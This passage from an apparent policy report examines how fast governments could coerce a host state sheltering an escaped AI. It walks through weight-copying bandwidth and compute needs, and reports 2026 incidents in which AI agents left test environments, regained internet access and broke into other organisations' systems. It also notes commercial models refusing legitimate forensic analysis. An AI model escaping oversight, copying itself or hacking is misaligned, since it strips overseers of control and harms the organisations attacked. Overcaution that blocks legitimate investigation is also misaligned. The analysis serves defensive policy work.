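| Masood Azhar | Mumbai attacks, November 2008 | Within 5 months (India's request to the UN) | 10 years and 5 months (UN listing) | He never stood trial |
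| Pakistan and the FATF | Motion to grey-list Pakistan, February 2018 | 4 months (action plan) | 4 months (grey listing) | 56 months: Pakistan left the list, 52 months after joining it |

The United States quickly used force against the Taliban, who never complied with its demands. Libya and Pakistan did much of what the coercing states asked, but it took them years.

Hosts have occasionally yielded much faster. Pakistan accepted seven American demands in September 2001 the day after it received them, though it carried out its promises selectively. Syria expelled Öcalan within days after Turkey threatened war. Both governments faced a credible threat from a stronger state and could begin to comply by giving orders to their own officials.

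### What made the fast cases fast

Al-Qaeda killed hundreds of people in 1998 and thousands in 2001, and American officials blamed it within days each time. After the Lockerbie bombing, investigators took almost three years to charge anyone, and Britain and the United States could hardly demand the handover of suspects they had not identified.

In 2001 Washington also had a plan to work from, and the attacks compressed its three-year timetable for pressing the Taliban into weeks.

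The Taliban were also weak and had no powerful protector once Pakistan agreed to abandon them. China protected Azhar for ten years, and Libya had European customers for its oil.

A case involving a sheltered AI might meet none of these conditions. The AI could do great damage by stealing data or money without killing anyone, its victims might not know what had attacked them, and its host could be a middle power with an ally on the Security Council.

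### How long copying takes

Suppose that a model's weights take up two terabytes, or 2 trillion bytes. Each byte is 8 bits, so the file contains 16 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is common in data centres, carries 10 billion bits a second:

**16 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes**

This assumes that the connection runs at full speed and that the AI has somewhere to store the file. At 1 gigabit per second the transfer would take about four and a half hours, and at 100 megabits nearly two days. In the 13 days between the embassy bombings and the American missile strikes, one 10-gigabit connection could have sent about 700 copies.

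Running those copies is much harder. Two terabytes would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips, so in practice each running copy would need four servers with eight chips each. At the prices and power use given earlier, those chips would cost about $1 million and draw about 40 kilowatts. A thousand copies would need 32,000 chips, $1 billion and 40 megawatts, as much power as a sizeable data centre uses. Anyone starting from nothing has to order the chips, arrange the electricity and fit out a building. This takes months, and suppliers, power companies and anyone monitoring satellite images can notice it.

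The comparison has two weaknesses. One running copy can work on many tasks at once, so the number of copies understates how much work an AI can do. And the months of warning apply only if the AI needs a new data centre, which it may not, because the host may already own one, or the AI may rent or hijack machines elsewhere.

### How long people took to notice in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, another American AI company, discovered that their models had left test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. These episodes are the best available evidence of how long people take to notice an escape. They are a poor guide to how often models escape, because the companies were testing the models' hacking skills with safeguards reduced or switched off, and in Anthropic's cases a setup error had left the internet connection open.

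According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's AI agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An internal team saw signs of this at the time, but the managers who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know what those signs meant. They had the affected software rebuilt, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the break-in and 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access.

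Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company correctly blamed an autonomous AI system but could not identify the model. It had already gone to the police by then, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. It then switched to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A government that expects to investigate an AI attack should have such a model ready.

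Anthropic took longer to notice its incidents. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest break-ins happened in April, but the company began looking only on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. It found all three incidents by the next day, in a review of 141,006 test runs, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

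More cases followed. In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked into another company's systems during a test, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026).

In the two cases with detailed timelines, the developer identified its own model and disclosed this. A government that wanted to keep an escaped AI would have strong reasons to withhold its logs, so outsiders would probably need longer than nine days to establish what had happened.

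### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

Uncertainty about who is responsible can also push a government towards the wrong response. Smith and colleagues explored this for RAND in four two-hour exercises, run over two months from spring 2025, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers.

By the report's count, the four groups had 50 places. Current or former government officials filled 17, seven of which went to people who had held very senior posts, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. All 11 participants in the fourth exercise came from government, but only one of the 12 in the third did.

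In the first half of the scenario, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories. The designers chose the one-week gap, so it is not an estimate of how long attribution would take. In the OpenAI case, attribution took nine days from the break-in, with the developer cooperating.

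Participants' views of how to treat China depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to pre-empt China around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

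The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask it for urgent help at the same time. Participants also said they would favour more aggressive action if they did not know whether more attacks were coming.

Two-hour discussions of a single scenario cannot predict what a real government would do. But the dilemma does not depend on who took part, and it is worse when a host state is involved. If an attack comes from a data centre in another country, that country's government may have ordered it, may be sheltering the AI, or may be another victim.

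### A model withdrawn in a day

The US government can act much faster against a company subject to US law. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the US treasury secretary about it on 11 June.

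Accounts of the next morning differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks in which the administration failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic received a formal order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut everyone out. Both models were offline by 10 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived.

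The evidence was much weaker than one would expect from how quickly the government acted. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. A US official said the government had run its own tests, but cybersecurity experts wrote that other leading models had the same problem, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, once the company had added a filter against the technique.

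Fable had not escaped, so this was a much easier problem than stopping a rogue AI. Anthropic controlled access to the models, faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed, and wanted to stay in business in the United States. A foreign government that is sheltering an AI may have none of these reasons to obey. If an American cloud company runs the data centre, Washington could order the company to cut the AI off without waiting for the host government to agree, but it could not do this if the host government runs the machines itself.

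### Is coercion too slow?

Even if each step matched the fastest time on record, a host state might agree to switch off an AI too late for that to be enough. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own models. In 2001 the United States presented its demands to Pakistan two days after the September 11 attacks, and Pakistan accepted them a day later. Together these steps take 12 days, though no real case has combined them. In that time an AI with a 10-gigabit connection could send out about 650 copies of itself. If investigators cut the nine days to one, it could still send out more than 200.

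The opposing argument is that a stored copy of the AI does nothing until it has chips to run on. The coercing state therefore only has to stop the AI from gaining enough computing power to become much more dangerous, not prevent every copy, and it has months to do so if the AI would need new data centres. A willing host can also comply faster than any government in the older cases, because it can cut the power within hours, whereas finding a fugitive may take years.

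Each argument is right about a different danger. An AI can do serious harm with very little computing power, as GPT-6.2 Astra's $50 break-in showed in Britain's tests. Coercion is probably too slow to prevent attacks like that, so defenders would have to rely on their own security. An AI that runs a host's ministries or designs its own successors would need far more computing power. Coercion might be fast enough to limit that growth in computing power, unless the host already has the chips.

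### What would make the response faster

Governments could save the most time by agreeing in advance what evidence would trigger each step. They have no common standard even for the simpler question of when a method of bypassing a model's safeguards is serious enough to act on. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The draft standard scores how much new capability the method unlocks, for how many tasks, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A similar scale for escaped AIs could score whether the system is copying itself, how much computing power it has, what it is attacking, and whether anyone can still shut it down.

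The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes two bills in the US Congress. The Frontier Act would let the government suspend models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. A working shutdown mechanism could prevent some escapes from becoming international disputes, but neither bill would give the US government authority over a foreign government's data centres.

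Sanctions take time partly because officials have to write them. Friendly governments could now draft the Security Council resolution for a new AI sanctions list, along with national orders to cut off chips and cloud services, leaving blanks for the names of the host state and the AI system. The drafts should also state what would end the penalties, as the Security Council did for Libya in 1998. Otherwise governments may rush to issue the threat and only later assure the host that complying would end the penalties.

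Governments could speed up attribution by setting up a joint technical team with the right to see logs from developers, cloud companies and victims. In July 2026 Hugging Face had the record of the attack and OpenAI had the record of its agents' actions, and neither could identify the culprit alone. If the team included engineers from several countries, a host would also find it harder to dismiss the findings as a rival's propaganda. Participants in all four RAND exercises thought cooperation with China would be vital, and wanted a private channel to Beijing in place before any crisis.

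They also looked for "no-regret" steps, which make sense whoever is responsible. These included protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Governments can take such steps while investigators are still working.

### The danger of moving too fast

The United States took 13 days to strike the al-Shifa plant in 1998, based on a single soil sample. An attack by an AI could be even easier to misread. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, giving them a base for further attacks. Anyone tracing an attack from that base would have found an innocent company first. If the hijacked machines had been in another country, investigators might have blamed its government.

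Automatic triggers would increase this danger, because an AI or a hostile state could plant evidence to set them off. The coercing state can reduce the risk by moving quickly only on steps that it can undo. One possible schedule would be:

| When | Step | Evidence needed | Can the coercing state undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within hours | Notify the host, ask it to isolate the machines and warn other states | Signs that the AI is running there | Yes |
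| Within days | Have cloud companies suspend the accounts the AI is using | Evidence linking those accounts to the AI | Yes, though innocent customers may lose service |
| Within weeks | Impose sanctions on the host | Proof that the host knew and refused to act | Mostly, though trade may be slow to recover |
| Only after refusal, unless many lives are at immediate risk | Sabotage or strike the data centre | Independent confirmation of the location and of who controls the AI | No |

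The government's order against Fable 5 rested on disputed evidence, but the government could lift it after 18 days. It could not have rebuilt a bombed data centre in that time, or brought back anyone who died there.
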